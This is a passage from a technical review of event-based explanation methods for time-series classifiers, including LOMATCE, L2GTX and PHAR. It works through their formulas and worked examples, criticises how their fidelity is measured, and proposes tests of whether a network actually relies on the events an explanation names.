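In 2023, the tree method introduced a surrogate whose columns are named events. Rule-based surrogates for time-series classifiers already existed. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) describes one from 2021 for a neural network that classifies maritime data. Mekonnen's 2025 overview nevertheless describes the tree method as the first attempt, to the author's knowledge, to explain time-series classifiers globally with rules or trees.

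The Dublin group has since moved from the single tree to LOMATCE and L2GTX, which start from single predictions. In the L2GTX paper, Mekonnen and colleagues criticise their earlier approach because its global fidelity depends entirely on how well one surrogate approximates the network, with no control over how faithful the explanation is for any particular series. A tree can average 0.89 fidelity and still be wrong on nearly every beat in some group. Reporting the fidelity and the number of held-out series at each leaf would partly address this without a new method. On ECG200, 15 held-out beats spread over five or six leaves would leave about three per rule.

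Mozolewski and colleagues describe the event rules as proxies for the model's behaviour, not causal explanations. The rules can have high fidelity even if the network doesn't rely on the events they name. Their own method, PHAR, also starts from single predictions. It converts the importance scores of individual time steps into a rule made of value ranges for each series.

*TSProto* (Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) also builds a decision tree, but on typical shapes instead of events. It uses importance scores to find the segments that seem to affect the network's output, then clusters them into these shapes. On 61 datasets, its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was on average 10% higher than those of competing readable models and methods based on typical shapes. Bobek and Nalepa also showed the method to 17 experts, who responded positively. TSProto's tree uses only the parts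 of a series that already have high importance scores, whereas the Dublin tree counts every small rise, whether or not the network responds to it. But the scores may be wrong, and Mozolewski and colleagues, who include Bobek and Nalepa, object that they only mark regions that might be relevant and don't show how the model uses them.

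## Explaining a single prediction with events

LOMATCE, the Dublin group's method for explaining single predictions, fits a new surrogate for each series rather than one tree for the whole dataset. The surrogate only has to match the network on that series and on altered copies of it.

The idea comes from LIME, which *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) describes for time series. LIME cuts the series into segments and makes copies of it, replacing some segments in each copy with uninformative values, such as zeros. Each copy has a mask, a row of ones and zeros that records which segments it kept. The black box scores every copy, and a linear model learns to predict the scores from the masks. If the third segment gets a coefficient of 0.3, keeping that segment adds about 0.3 to the predicted probability. LOMATCE alters its copies in much the same way, but its linear model uses counts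 of events instead of masks.

### From altered copies to scored events

The method has eight steps:

1. Copy the series many times. In each copy, replace randomly chosen segments with zeros, the segment's own mean, the mean of the whole series or random values. Keep the original as one of the samples.
2. Run the black box on every sample z and record p_z, the probability it gives to the class in question.
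3. Measure the distance d from the original to each sample by dynamic time warping.
4. Give each sample the weight π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²).
5. Extract the rises, falls, peaks and troughs from all the samples, and cluster each type with K-means.
6. Count each sample's events in every cluster, which gives a row of counts D_z.
7. Fit a linear model to the probabilities by ridge regression.
8. Rank the clusters by the size of their coefficients, and mark the original's events from the top clusters on its trace.

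Dynamic time warping compares two series after stretching them in time. It matches every value in one series to at least one value in the other, keeps the order, and chooses the matching with the smallest total difference. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) uses it with LIME because it tolerates time shifts. But LOMATCE's replacements don't shift anything, and the tolerance can hide a real change. For example, replacing the second value of 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 with zero gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The plateau now starts one step later, but the warping distance is 0, so the copy gets the same weight as the original.

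The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weights fall. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has a weight of 0.02. The distance is a total over the whole series, so it grows with the length of the series. If a typical copy of a 96-step heartbeat lies at distance σ, a similarly altered 500-step engine recording lies at about 5σ, where its weight is practically zero. Each dataset therefore needs its own σ.

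Ridge regression then chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_z π(z) (p_z − D_z · β)² + λ‖β‖².

The first term is the weighted squared error over all samples. The second adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which discourages large coefficients and keeps the solution unique when columns repeat each other. The loss printed in Mekonnen and colleagues' paper has no constant term, so a sample without any events would get a predicted probability of 0. Standard ridge software adds a constant, and so does the example below.

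Suppose a network gives a heartbeat a 0.9 probability of infarction. The beat has one steep rise and, later, one gentle fall. Three copies flatten the rise, the fall, or both, and σ is 2:

| Sample | Distance | Weight | Rises | Falls | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rise flattened | 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fall flattened | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
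| Both flattened | 2 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Without a penalty, the surrogate fits exactly, with an intercept of 0.2 and coefficients of 0.4 for the rise and 0.3 for the fall. With λ = 0.1, the coefficients shrink to 0.35 and 0.26, and the surrogate predicts 0.86 for the original series instead of 0.9. LOMATCE would rank the rise as the most important event and the fall as the second.

These coefficients are scores per event. A cluster of small rises with a coefficient of 0.04 would rank far below both, but if the beat contained 13 such rises, they would add 0.52 to the prediction. Ranking by coefficient therefore favours rare events over frequent ones. Multiplying each cluster's coefficient by the number of its events in the original beat would give the cluster's contribution to this prediction.

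### How well the linear model fits

In a preliminary test in 2024, Mekonnen and colleagues explained an FCN's predictions for 100 series from each of two datasets. The table gives the average fidelity, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Segments replaced with | ECG200 | GunPoint |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.76 (0.08) | 0.64 (0.10) |
| A mean | 0.67 (0.10) | 0.44 (0.17) |

Mekonnen and colleagues don't define the score, but in L2GTX the same group measures local fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the network's probabilities that the linear model accounts for. If the 2024 score is also R², the events account for less than half of the variation on GunPoint with mean replacement. They also don't specify which of their two means they used. The test sets held 15% of the data, or about 30 series each, so the 100 series must include repeats or come from several random splits.

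They suggest that zeros may preserve local interpretability better. But the two rows describe different sets of copies, and zeros may simply disturb the series more and so make the network's output vary more. That would raise R² even if the linear model's error stayed the same. For example, if the average squared error is 0.01 in both cases, R² is 0.75 when the network's probabilities have a variance of 0.04, but only 0.5 when the variance is 0.02. A builder who compares replacement methods should report the absolute error beside R².

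In the later L2GTX experiments, which covered six datasets and two networks, Mekonnen and colleagues report average local R² values from about 0.50 to 0.83. The values were highest on ECG200 for both networks. The lowest was for the LSTM-FCN on cylinder-bell-funnel, where one might expect events to work best. This may be partly because the method has no plateau event.

These averages don't show how well the surrogate fits close to the series it explains. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured this for 50 points near the decision boundary of a small neural network on artificial two-dimensional data. The score was similar to R², with 1 for perfect agreement with the network and 0 for doing no better than a constant. It averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 near the explained points, where 4% of the samples lay. Burger's surrogates gave every sample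 equal weight. LOMATCE's kernel gives closer samples more weight, which should reduce the problem. A builder can check by generating new perturbed copies of the series and scoring the surrogate separately on the nearest ones.

Mekonnen and colleagues also compared how well the full version of LOMATCE and three established methods, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, find the relevant time steps. Integrated Gradients scores each step by how the network's output responds along a path from a blank series to the real one. LOMATCE performed best on some datasets, and Mekonnen describes it as competitive overall. However, comparing time steps tests only whether an explanation has the right location, not whether it has the right event there.

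### Events that the replacement creates

Replacing a segment rarely removes an event cleanly. In the ten-value series from the section on extraction (0.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.15, 0.6), the main fall runs from step 4 to step 7 and has the parameters (4, 3, −0.27). Setting steps 5 to 7 to zero in a copy makes the series drop from 0.9 to 0 in one step. The extractor then records the fall (4, 1, −0.90), which is steeper than the one the replacement was meant to remove.

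If both falls belong to the same cluster, the count stays at 1, and the linear model can't attribute any change in the network's output to the fall. If they belong to different clusters, the cliff gets its own column and possibly a large coefficient, even though the original series has no cliff.

Filling the segment with its own mean, 0.43, instead leaves the copy with a one-step fall at step 4 and another fall from step 7 to step 9, and removes the small rise at step 7. Flat stretches can also add events. Depending on how the extractor handles ties, the stretch of zeros may have a trough at each end.

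These artefacts are easy to find. An event that the replacement doesn't touch keeps exactly the same parameters in every copy, so any event with new parameters lies inside or at the edge of a replaced segment. For each top cluster, the builder can calculate the share of its events that don't occur in the original. If the share is high, the coefficient mostly describes the replacement. A top cluster with no events from the original is an even clearer sign, but LOMATCE's picture wouldn't reveal it because there would be nothing to mark on the trace.

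The replacement method is the setting to vary, because Mekonnen found that it is crucial to the faithfulness of LOMATCE's explanations. An event that ranks highly only when segments are replaced with zeros deserves little trust. Joining the two ends of the segment with a straight line avoids sudden jumps, but it can't remove a fall that spans the segment, because the line falls as well. Removing one named event without changing the rest of the series takes a more careful edit, which a later section describes.

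### Copies unlike the training data

Patients don't produce heartbeats with 20 flat steps at average height. The training data contained no such beats, so the network's output on them may have little to do with how it classifies real ones. The linear model can still fit that output closely, so high fidelity doesn't rule out the problem.

Burger measured how often LIME produces unusual inputs when it alters census records. A detector that flagged 10.1% of real held-out records flagged 35.9% of LIME's altered ones. When Burger replaced LIME's sampling with records drawn from real neighbours, the surrogate's squared error on nearby real records fell from 0.017 to 0.006, and the most important feature changed in 90% of cases. The two procedures differ in several ways, so unrealistic inputs may not fully explain these changes. Census records aren't time series, but nothing in LOMATCE's replacements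 makes its copies more realistic.

The same check works for heartbeats. The builder measures how far each copy lies from its nearest training beats and does the same for real beats that the network didn't train on. If the copies are usually much farther away than the real beats, the explanation describes the network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

One remedy is to draw the replacement from real data. Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, treat realistic alteration as one of three open questions in adapting LIME to time series, along with how to choose segments and define a neighbourhood. Meng's 2024 thesis, *Advancing explainability in multivariate time series classification through generative models*, trains a generative model on the training data to produce altered series that stay within the same distribution. Copying the same time steps from another patient's beat takes less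 computation, but it can introduce a jump at each end. The donor's segment may also contain evidence of its own, so the builder should use many donors.

The other setting to vary is the kernel width. A smaller σ gives more influence to lightly altered copies, which are more likely to look real. If the top events change as σ shrinks, the original explanation relied on the heavily altered ones. But a narrow kernel leaves little to learn from. The effective number of samples is

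(Σ π)² / Σ π².

In the worked example, the effective number is 3.6 out of 4. Reducing σ from 2 to 0.5 lowers it to 1.1, so the linear model is fitted almost entirely to the original series. The coefficients shrink from 0.35 and 0.26 to 0.06 and 0.04, even though the network's outputs stay the same. A builder should report the effective number for every σ and ignore explanations where it is close to 1.

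### Events that share their weight

Flattening the steep rise in the worked example would also remove the peak that ends it. Suppose the event table has a column for that peak. It contains the same numbers as the column for the rise, and nothing in the data can separate the two. Ridge regression gives identical columns identical coefficients, because splitting a weight evenly makes the sum of squares smallest. With λ = 0.1 the scores become:

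| Event | Without the peak column | With the peak column |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Peak | no column | 0.18 |
| Fall | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The fall is now the most important event, even though the network and the copies haven't changed. An event can drop in the ranking merely because the vocabulary has two names for it.

In practice the two columns are rarely exactly the same. Noise may leave a small peak in a few copies that have lost the rise, and those copies determine how the weight is split. The problem also affects larger groups of events, because flattening ten jagged steps removes every small rise, fall, peak and trough among them at once.

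The scores can change with the random seed while the fidelity stays the same. Burger saw this in the census data. Drawing a second sample from the same real neighbours left the average squared error at 0.0064, but changed the most important feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling the columns independently, which breaks the links between features, changed it in 16% to 20% of cases, also with almost no effect on the error.

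A builder can measure the effect by repeating the explanation with several seeds and comparing the rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this for LIME on images by averaging the rank correlation between every pair of runs, so identical rankings score 1. That calculation requires the same list of features in every run, but LOMATCE clusters the events again each time, so "rise cluster 2" in one run may have no counterpart in the next. To compare runs, the builder can either keep the first run's clusters and vary only the copies, or match the clusters before comparing their scores.

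If two clusters nearly always appear and disappear together, adding their contributions is safer than ranking them separately. In the example, the rise and its peak together contribute 0.37, which ranks them above the fall again. The explanation should then name them as one event, "a rise to a peak".

LIME can also give misleading explanations even when the features are statistically independent. *Regional Explanations* (2026) applies it to a piecewise linear model with independent inputs, and LIME gives weight to a variable that the model doesn't use in the region of the explained inputs. Checking that the ranking is stable would not reveal this error.

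### Segments and value ranges

Segment-based explainers avoid some of these problems because their features are the segments the program alters. A mask records which segments a copy kept, even if the replacement creates abrupt jumps. LOMATCE also alters segments, but its linear model takes events as input, and these change only as a side effect. If all the events in a region disappear together, their counts carry little more information than a mask would. The names "rise" and "fall" then come from the extractor, without evidence that the network responds to those shapes.

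A builder can test whether the events add anything by fitting a second linear model to the masks of the same copies, which requires no new runs of the network. If the masks give an equally high R² on fresh copies, the event names may still help a reader, but the fidelity score is not a reason to use them.

PHAR, the method by Mozolewski and colleagues, describes values instead of movements. It selects the individual time steps that LIME or SHAP scores above a threshold. It then varies the values at those steps together and finds a range for each in which the network's label stays the same. These ranges, joined by "and", form the rule. Each rule has a coverage, the share of test series that satisfy it, and a confidence, the share of those series that the network puts in the rule's class.

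For one ECG200 beat, the rule derived from the SHAP scores has 14 conditions between steps 4 and 30, a confidence of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.02. The test set has 50 of the 200 beats, so the rule covers only the explained beat, and its confidence has to be 1.00. Anchor, a method that searches for rules directly, finds a rule with only two conditions for the same beat. The value must be at most 0.58 at step 42 and at most 0.23 at step 51. Ten test beats satisfy both conditions, and the network gives nine of them the same label as the explained beat.

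Mozolewski and colleagues tested PHAR on 43 datasets, although Anchor, LIME and SHAP each finished within the time budget on only 58% to 65% of them. Anchor did slightly better than the converted LIME and SHAP rules on scores that combine confidence and coverage. Merging rules from several methods generally brought no significant gain over Anchor alone. A typical rule had about 24 conditions before merging, although the tuning procedure penalises rules with more than ten. The procedure chose its settings by their performance on the test set, so the reported confidence and coverage are probably too high.

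A value range preserves the height of the trace, which LOMATCE's rises and falls leave out, but not its direction. Nine of the SHAP rule's conditions cover steps 22 to 30. A trace that rises steadily from about 0.2 to 1.2 over those steps can satisfy all nine, and so can one that falls from 0.95 to 0.25.

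## Combining single explanations into a summary for each class

LOMATCE explains one prediction at a time, so explaining 30 heartbeats produces 30 lists of important events, each based on its own clusters. Mekonnen and colleagues built L2GTX to condense such lists into one summary per class. For example, a line in the summary for the infarction class might be "a rise that starts at step 20 ± 3 and lasts 5 ± 1 steps", with a bar showing its importance.

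L2GTX works as follows:

1. Sample 15 series per class at random, or 30 for the larger datasets (FordA, FordB and cylinder-bell-funnel).
2. Explain each series with LOMATCE and keep the clusters with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.
3. Merge similar clusters of the same event type across the series.
4. Build a matrix with a row for each series and a column for each merged cluster, and score the columns.
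5. Pick a set number of series, B, that between them cover the high-scoring clusters.
6. Pool the picked series' events in each covered cluster, and report their mean and standard deviation.

### Merging clusters across series

L2GTX merges clusters whose centres are close, using agglomerative hierarchical clustering, which starts with each centre in its own group, repeatedly joins the two closest groups, and records the distance at each join. The builder chooses a percentile p, and L2GTX keeps only the joins whose distance is at most the p-th percentile of the recorded distances.

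For example, five clusters of rises could have the same duration and slope, with centres that start at steps 10, 12, 20, 50 and 53. Mekonnen and colleagues don't specify how they measure the distance between two groups. If they use the average distance between members, the clusters merge at distances of 2, 3, 9 and 37.5. At p = 50, the cut falls at 6 and leaves three clusters: {10, 12}, {20} and {50, 53}. At p = 95, it falls at about 33 and leaves two: {10, 12, 20} and {50, 53}.

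The percentile p mostly determines how many clusters remain, not how similar their members are. Merging 100 centres into one cluster always takes 99 joins, so setting p = 95 leaves out the five longest and produces six clusters, however far apart the centres are. Setting p = 25 produces about 75 clusters. A builder who wants "similar" to mean the same thing in every dataset should set the cut as a distance, with a tolerance for each parameter.

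### Scoring the clusters and picking series

The matrix entry for series i and merged cluster j adds up the LOMATCE scores of all the series' own clusters that went into the merged one:

M_ij = Σ_k I(C_ik), over the clusters C_ik merged into G_j.

Here I(C_ik) is the ridge coefficient of cluster k in series i. Scores with opposite signs can cancel in this sum. For example, if a beat has two clusters of rises with scores of 0.3 and −0.3, and the merge joins them, the entry is 0 and both disappear from the later steps.

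The score of a merged cluster is

I_j = √(Σ_i |M_ij|).

L2GTX takes this score and the next step from *submodular pick*, a procedure in the original LIME paper, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The score measures total importance, so a cluster with an entry of 0.9 in one series scores the same as a cluster with entries of 0.1 in nine series.

L2GTX then picks series one at a time. Each time, it takes the series with the largest gain, which is the total score of the clusters that the series would newly cover:

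gain(i) = Σ_j I_j, over the uncovered clusters j with M_ij > 0.

This greedy selection doesn't always find the best set, but *Why Should I Trust You?* notes that it reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

In that paper's experiments, people who saw explanations chosen this way did better than people who saw randomly chosen ones at telling which of two text classifiers would work on new data. Those people read the chosen explanations directly, whereas L2GTX uses the pick only to decide which events to average, so the result doesn't show that L2GTX's summaries help readers.

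### An important cluster that the pick never covers

Suppose three series and three merged clusters give this matrix:

| Series | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Gain at the first pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Cluster score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | |

L2GTX picks series 1, which covers clusters 1 and 3. Cluster 2 has the same score as cluster 1 because the score uses absolute values, but no series can cover it because coverage counts only positive entries. The summary therefore leaves out cluster 2 even with B = 3, when every series is picked. After the first pick, the remaining gains are all zero, so the order of the other picks is arbitrary.

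This holds if the program puts signed scores in the matrix, as the formulas state. *Why Should I Trust You?* uses absolute values instead, so a feature with a negative weight also counts as covered. With absolute values, series 2 here would be picked first, with a gain of 1.90, and either of the other two would complete the coverage.

The omission may be deliberate, because Mekonnen planned in 2025 to maximise the coverage of clusters "with positive importance scores". A summary of the evidence for a class can reasonably leave out the evidence against it. But the score should then ignore negative entries too. Otherwise, the pick will favour series for covering clusters that mostly count against the class. A cluster with entries of 0.1, −0.8 and −0.9 has a score of 1.34, higher than any in the table, and the single 0.1 is enough to cover it. It would get the longest bar in the summary although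 it lowers the class probability in two of the three series.

The same event can plausibly have opposite effects in different series. *CoLaX* (2026), a method that explains single predictions in context, is based on the observation that identical local patterns can matter differently depending on the rest of the series. L2GTX can't separate such cases because it merges clusters using only their centres. A builder can at least print how many series have a positive score for each cluster and how many have a negative one.

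### What the summary reports

For a merged cluster of rises or falls, the summary gives the mean and standard deviation of the start time and duration. For peaks or troughs, it gives the same statistics for the time and value. The summary omits the slope, although LOMATCE records one for every rise and fall. A rise described as starting at step 20 and lasting 5 steps could therefore be gradual or steep.

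The summary also omits the counts, so a reader can't tell whether a typical infarction beat has one such rise or 13.

Mekonnen and colleagues' text shows that they mean to pool events only from the clusters merged into G_j. The printed formula instead pools the events from all of a series' clusters, which would give every merged cluster the same events. Only events from the original series should enter the averages, although LOMATCE's clusters also contain events from the altered copies.

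### When the average describes no event

A merged cluster for infarction might contain ten rises, five starting at step 20 and five at step 60. The summary would then say "starts at 40 ± 20", although no rise starts near step 40. A cluster whose starts are spread evenly between steps 5 and 75 would produce the same line.

Unequal groups are harder to notice. With nine rises at step 20 and one at step 70, the summary is "25 ± 15". A reader who takes this as a range from 10 to 40 would expect rises at step 35, where there are none, and miss the one at step 70.

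Averaging each parameter separately can also produce a combination of values that appears nowhere in the cluster. If the cluster contains equal numbers of long early rises (start 20, duration 10) and short late ones (start 60, duration 2), the summary describes a rise that starts at step 40 and lasts 6 steps.

Pooling gives more weight to series with many events. If 13 smooth beats each have one rise at step 20, and one jagged beat has 13 rises around step 70, the mean start is step 45, because the jagged beat counts as much as the other 13 together. Averaging within each series before averaging across them would lower the mean to about step 24, but it still wouldn't show that the starts fall into two groups.

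Stronger merging makes mixed clusters more likely, and the summaries Mekonnen and colleagues show use their strongest setting, p = 95. The simplest remedy is to plot every event's start time as a dot under the summary line. The builder can also check automatically by splitting each cluster in two and comparing the standard deviation before and after. Splitting an evenly spread cluster down the middle halves its standard deviation, while splitting the groups at 20 and 60 reduces it from 20 to 0. If the standard deviation falls to well under half its original value, the summary should describe two events.

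### Results on six datasets

Mekonnen and colleagues tested L2GTX with the FCN and the LSTM-FCN, using four merge percentiles and three random seeds. Their measure, global faithfulness, is the average R² of the local surrogates for the picked series. The table shows it for the weakest and strongest merging:

| Dataset | FCN, p = 25 | FCN, p = 95 | LSTM-FCN, p = 25 | LSTM-FCN, p = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
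| ECG200 | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.828 | 0.831 |
| GunPoint | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.617 | 0.638 |
| Coffee | 0.683 | 0.678 | 0.617 | 0.608 |
| FordA | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.618 | 0.627 |
| FordB | 0.675 | 0.673 | 0.661 | 0.655 |
| Cylinder-bell-funnel | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.519 | 0.502 |

Merging hardly changes the figures. The largest difference between any two settings is 0.05, for GunPoint with the LSTM-FCN, and for every other combination of dataset and classifier it is below 0.02. Mekonnen and colleagues conclude that L2GTX compresses the explanations without making them less faithful.

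They also examined two datasets in detail. For Coffee, the summaries of both networks emphasise positions 210 to 240 in the spectrum. Tall peaks dominate the Robusta summary, while the Arabica summary spreads importance over lower peaks and troughs. This fits earlier spectroscopy, in which Robusta tends to have stronger intensities and Arabica deeper valleys.

However, the heights in these summaries come from the spectra. If Robusta beans have taller peaks in that region, any cluster of Robusta peaks there would show this, regardless of what the network uses. The greater emphasis on troughs for Arabica depends on the importance scores, so it is more informative about the network. The dataset has only 48 series and the networks trained on 70% of them, so at least half of the 30 series used for each pair of summaries must have been training data.

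For ECG200, the summary for normal beats contains many events of moderate importance, and the one for infarctions has fewer, more pronounced events. Mekonnen and colleagues find that this matches general descriptions of healthy and diseased heartbeats, but they had no clinical annotations to compare it with. If the bars show the cluster scores I_j, the square root in those scores makes importance look more evenly spread than it is. A cluster with nine times the total importance of another would get a bar only three times as long.

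### Why merging can't lower the score

The faithfulness measure is

GF(S) = (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} R²_i,

where S is the set of picked series and R²_i is the fit of the surrogate that LOMATCE made for series i. LOMATCE fits these surrogates before L2GTX merges anything. The merged clusters, their means and their spreads don't appear in the formula. If a faulty program printed "a rise at step 500" on every line of a heartbeat summary, GF would stay the same.

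Merging can affect GF only by changing which series L2GTX picks. If three surrogates have R² values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and L2GTX picks two of their series, GF is between 0.65 and 0.75, however poor the merge is.

In the experiments, the merge setting may not even have affected which series were picked. Mekonnen and colleagues set B equal to the number of series sampled per class. If their program picks series separately for each class, as the class summaries and class-averaged scores suggest, it picks the entire sample at every merge setting. The small differences in the table would then come from rerunning the random parts of the method. If the program instead picks from all classes together, as the printed algorithm does, it picks half of the sample for two-class datasets and a third for cylinder-bell-funnel.

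The stable figures therefore don't show that merging preserves faithfulness, only how well the local surrogates fit.

### Predicting the network's labels from the summary

A measure of the merged summary has to use the merged summary. One option is to predict the network's labels from it:

1. Fix the merged clusters, their printed ranges and their average signed score for each class.
2. Take new series that played no part in building the summary, and count their events in each range.
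3. For each class, multiply each count by the cluster's score, add the results and a constant for the class, and predict the class with the highest total.
4. Calculate how often the prediction matches the network's label, and repeat this for each merge percentile.

Ten infarction beats might each have a rise at step 20 or 60, as in the earlier example, while ten normal beats each have a single rise at step 40. If the network labels all 20 beats correctly and every local surrogate fits perfectly, GF is 1 before and after merging. When the summary keeps the two infarction groups separate, a reader who looks for rises at 20 or 60 matches the network on all 20 beats. When it merges them into "40 ± 20", a reader who takes this as a range from 20 to 60 calls every beat an infarction and matches the network on only ten.

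Researchers already use this kind of test for classifiers of tabular data. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) combines local explanations into rules for each class and compares the rules with the network's labels on held-out data. The paper explains 50 networks for each of 14 datasets, because equally accurate networks can differ in how hard they are to explain. For one network that predicts blood donation, CFIRE's two rules had an F1 score of 0.835, while two rules from CEGA, which also starts from local explanations, scored 0.036. Averaging how well the local explanations fit could not have revealed this difference.

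*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of merging directly. The method gradually merges local linear models into a tree with a single explanation at the top. At each level, the researchers give every test point the merged explanation of its nearest training point, and calculate R² between that explanation's predictions and the black box's. A merge that loses something important can lower this R².

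They also asked 30 data scientists, ten for each of three methods, to predict a loan classifier's output from summaries of four groups of applicants. People who used the new method's summaries had an average squared error of about 0.036, lower than with either alternative. They matched applicants to the right group in about 7 of 10 trials, compared with fewer than 3 of 10 for people who used the other methods.

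Another way to shorten a set of explanations is to select a few instead of averaging them. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) keeps a few of the original local models unchanged and uses them to predict the black box's output on unseen data. On many datasets, five models did about as well as the full set of 500. The equivalent for L2GTX would be to show five heartbeats with their own LOMATCE explanations, which avoids showing an average rise that no beat contains.

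Seppäläinen and colleagues also found that on a census dataset, a single linear model for everyone had a lower average error on unseen people than the full set of local models, although it was accurate enough for only about 60% of those people. A builder should therefore compare L2GTX with a simple model as well. The decision tree over events is an obvious choice, and the comparison would be fair if the tree had as many conditions as the summary has lines.

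## Checking whether the classifier relies on the named event

Suppose a network labels a heartbeat an infarction whenever the beat's highest value is above 0.7. In the recorded beats, every rise of at least three steps ends above 0.7, and beats without such a rise stay below 0.3. A surrogate that checks only for such a rise agrees with the network on every recorded beat, so its fidelity is 1, even though the network doesn't use the event that the surrogate names.

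Changing two values in one series is enough to expose the mistake. The ten-value series from the section on extraction starts 0.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, and its later rises last one step each. If the second and third values become 0.0, the first rise also lasts one step, so the surrogate changes its label to normal. The network's label stays the same because the highest value is still 0.9.

More recorded beats wouldn't help, because the long rise and the high value come together in all of them. Reliance is about what happens when one changes and the other doesn't. If f is the network's output for a class, x is a series and x′ is a copy in which only the event differs, then the effect of the event is

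f(x) − f(x′).

LOMATCE alters series before it fits its surrogate, but replacing a whole segment here would remove both the long rise and the high value.

### Three claims in one explanation

Take the explanation "this beat has a high infarction probability because of the steep rise from step 20 to step 25". It makes three claims, and each can be false even if the ones before it are true:

- The region matters. Something between steps 20 and 25 affects the output.
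- The kind of event matters. The output depends on the signal rising there, and not just on how high it gets.
- The parameter values matter. The output depends on when the rise starts, how long it lasts or how steep it is.

To test the first claim, the builder replaces the region and looks at the classifier's output. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) describes six replacements: zeros, the average of all series at the same step, the average of all values, random noise around either average (two options), and the same steps from another series. The first five are meant to remove information. For the last, the paper's experiments average over ten other series.

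A classifier sometimes relies on an event being missing. For one GunPoint recording, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that a shapelet-based classifier relied mostly on the absence of a dip where the actor had lowered an arm. There is no event to remove in such a case, so the builder has to test the explanation by inserting the dip and seeing whether the label changes.

### Replacing a rise with another shape

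For the second claim, the builder keeps the values at both ends of the rise and changes the path between them. If the signal climbs from 0 at step 20 to 1.2 at step 25, these are two useful alternatives:

| Path | Values at steps 20 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Original rise | 0, 0.24, 0.48, 0.72, 0.96, 1.2 |
| Late jump | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.2 |
| Broken climb | 0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.9, 0.6, 1.2 |

Both alternatives still rise, because any path from 0 to 1.2 must rise somewhere, but neither contains the five-step rise with a slope of 0.24. If the network's output hardly changes, it doesn't depend on that rise, although it may still depend on the signal reaching 1.2.

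Removing the rise altogether requires changing the values after it. The builder can hold the signal at 0 until step 25 and lower every later value by 1.2. This keeps all the later rises and falls, but in a 96-step beat it lowers the average by 0.93. Series in the UCR archive usually have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the edited beat would be a very unusual input for the network. Standardising it again would restore the mean but change all the other values.

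A gentler version fades the correction out, lowering step 25 by 1.2, step 26 by 1.15, and so on, until the edited beat rejoins the original at step 49. The average then falls by only 0.18, and the steep rise becomes an extra slope of 0.05 per step over 24 steps. This edit also removes the high values after the rise, so the builder also needs the late jump. If the output falls after the fade but not after the late jump, the network probably depends on the height rather than the steady climb.

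### Changing the parameters

Testing the third claim means moving, stretching and rescaling the event by several amounts and plotting the output against each amount. If an explanation places a rise at "step 20 ± 3", the output should fall once the rise has moved more than about three steps. An FCN's output may well stay flat as the rise moves, because the network adds up its filters' responses over the whole trace.

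A rise's height equals its duration times its average slope, so changing one of these changes at least one of the others. Doubling the duration halves the slope if the height is held fixed, and doubles the height if the slope is held fixed. A builder should try both. If the output follows the height in both cases, the network depends on height, which the event's three parameters (start, duration and slope) give only indirectly.

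These edits matter in practice because the speed or scale of an action can determine its class (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025, *Local Explanation Methods for Time Series Classification Models*). An explanation that only marks the action's location can't show whether the network uses speed or scale.

### Controls

A drop in the output after an edit shows only that the network responds to the edit. Several controls help to show whether it responds to the loss of the event.

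The first is to make edits of the same length and total size in other places. By luck alone, the edit to the event would lower the output more than every one of 19 randomly placed edits 1 time in 20. A ranking of several events needs a comparison too. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) deletes parts of a series in order of importance, then repeats the test in random order and in reverse. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall fastest when the most important parts are deleted first and slowest when they are deleted last.

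The same test uses three replacements: zeros (the original choice), equal proportions, and the average proportions from the training data. The classifier receives each part as a set of proportions that measure how much it resembles each of several learned patterns. These must add up to 1, so zeros are an impossible input, while the other two replacements are possible. A result that appears only with zeros may therefore be an effect of the impossible input.

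For heartbeats, the equivalent is to use pieces of real beats and align them. Mozolewski's *Beyond Heatmaps* presents a method that does this for 12-channel heart recordings. It takes a typical recording from another diagnosis, warps it so that its main spikes line up with the patient's, and swaps in as few important segments as it can to change the label. The alignment raised a measure of stability under small time shifts from 0.53 to 0.76. The method changed the label in 81.3% of cases overall and in 98.9% of infarctions.

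A changed label shows that the swapped segments together can alter the decision, but not which event within them was responsible. The method also keeps swapping segments until the label changes. To measure how much the choice of segments mattered, we would need to know how often swapping the same number of randomly chosen segments changes the label, which Mozolewski doesn't report.

Finally, the builder can retrain the same design from different random starting weights to see whether the reliance is specific to one network. The builder can also train it on shuffled labels to test the explanation method. If the explanation is still the same steep rise, it probably comes from the data or the replacement and not from anything the original network learned.

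### An invented example

Suppose LOMATCE gives the rise from step 20 to step 25 a coefficient of 0.40 for infarction. The builder then edits the beat and runs the network on each version. **All the probabilities in this table are invented.**

| Edit | Infarction probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
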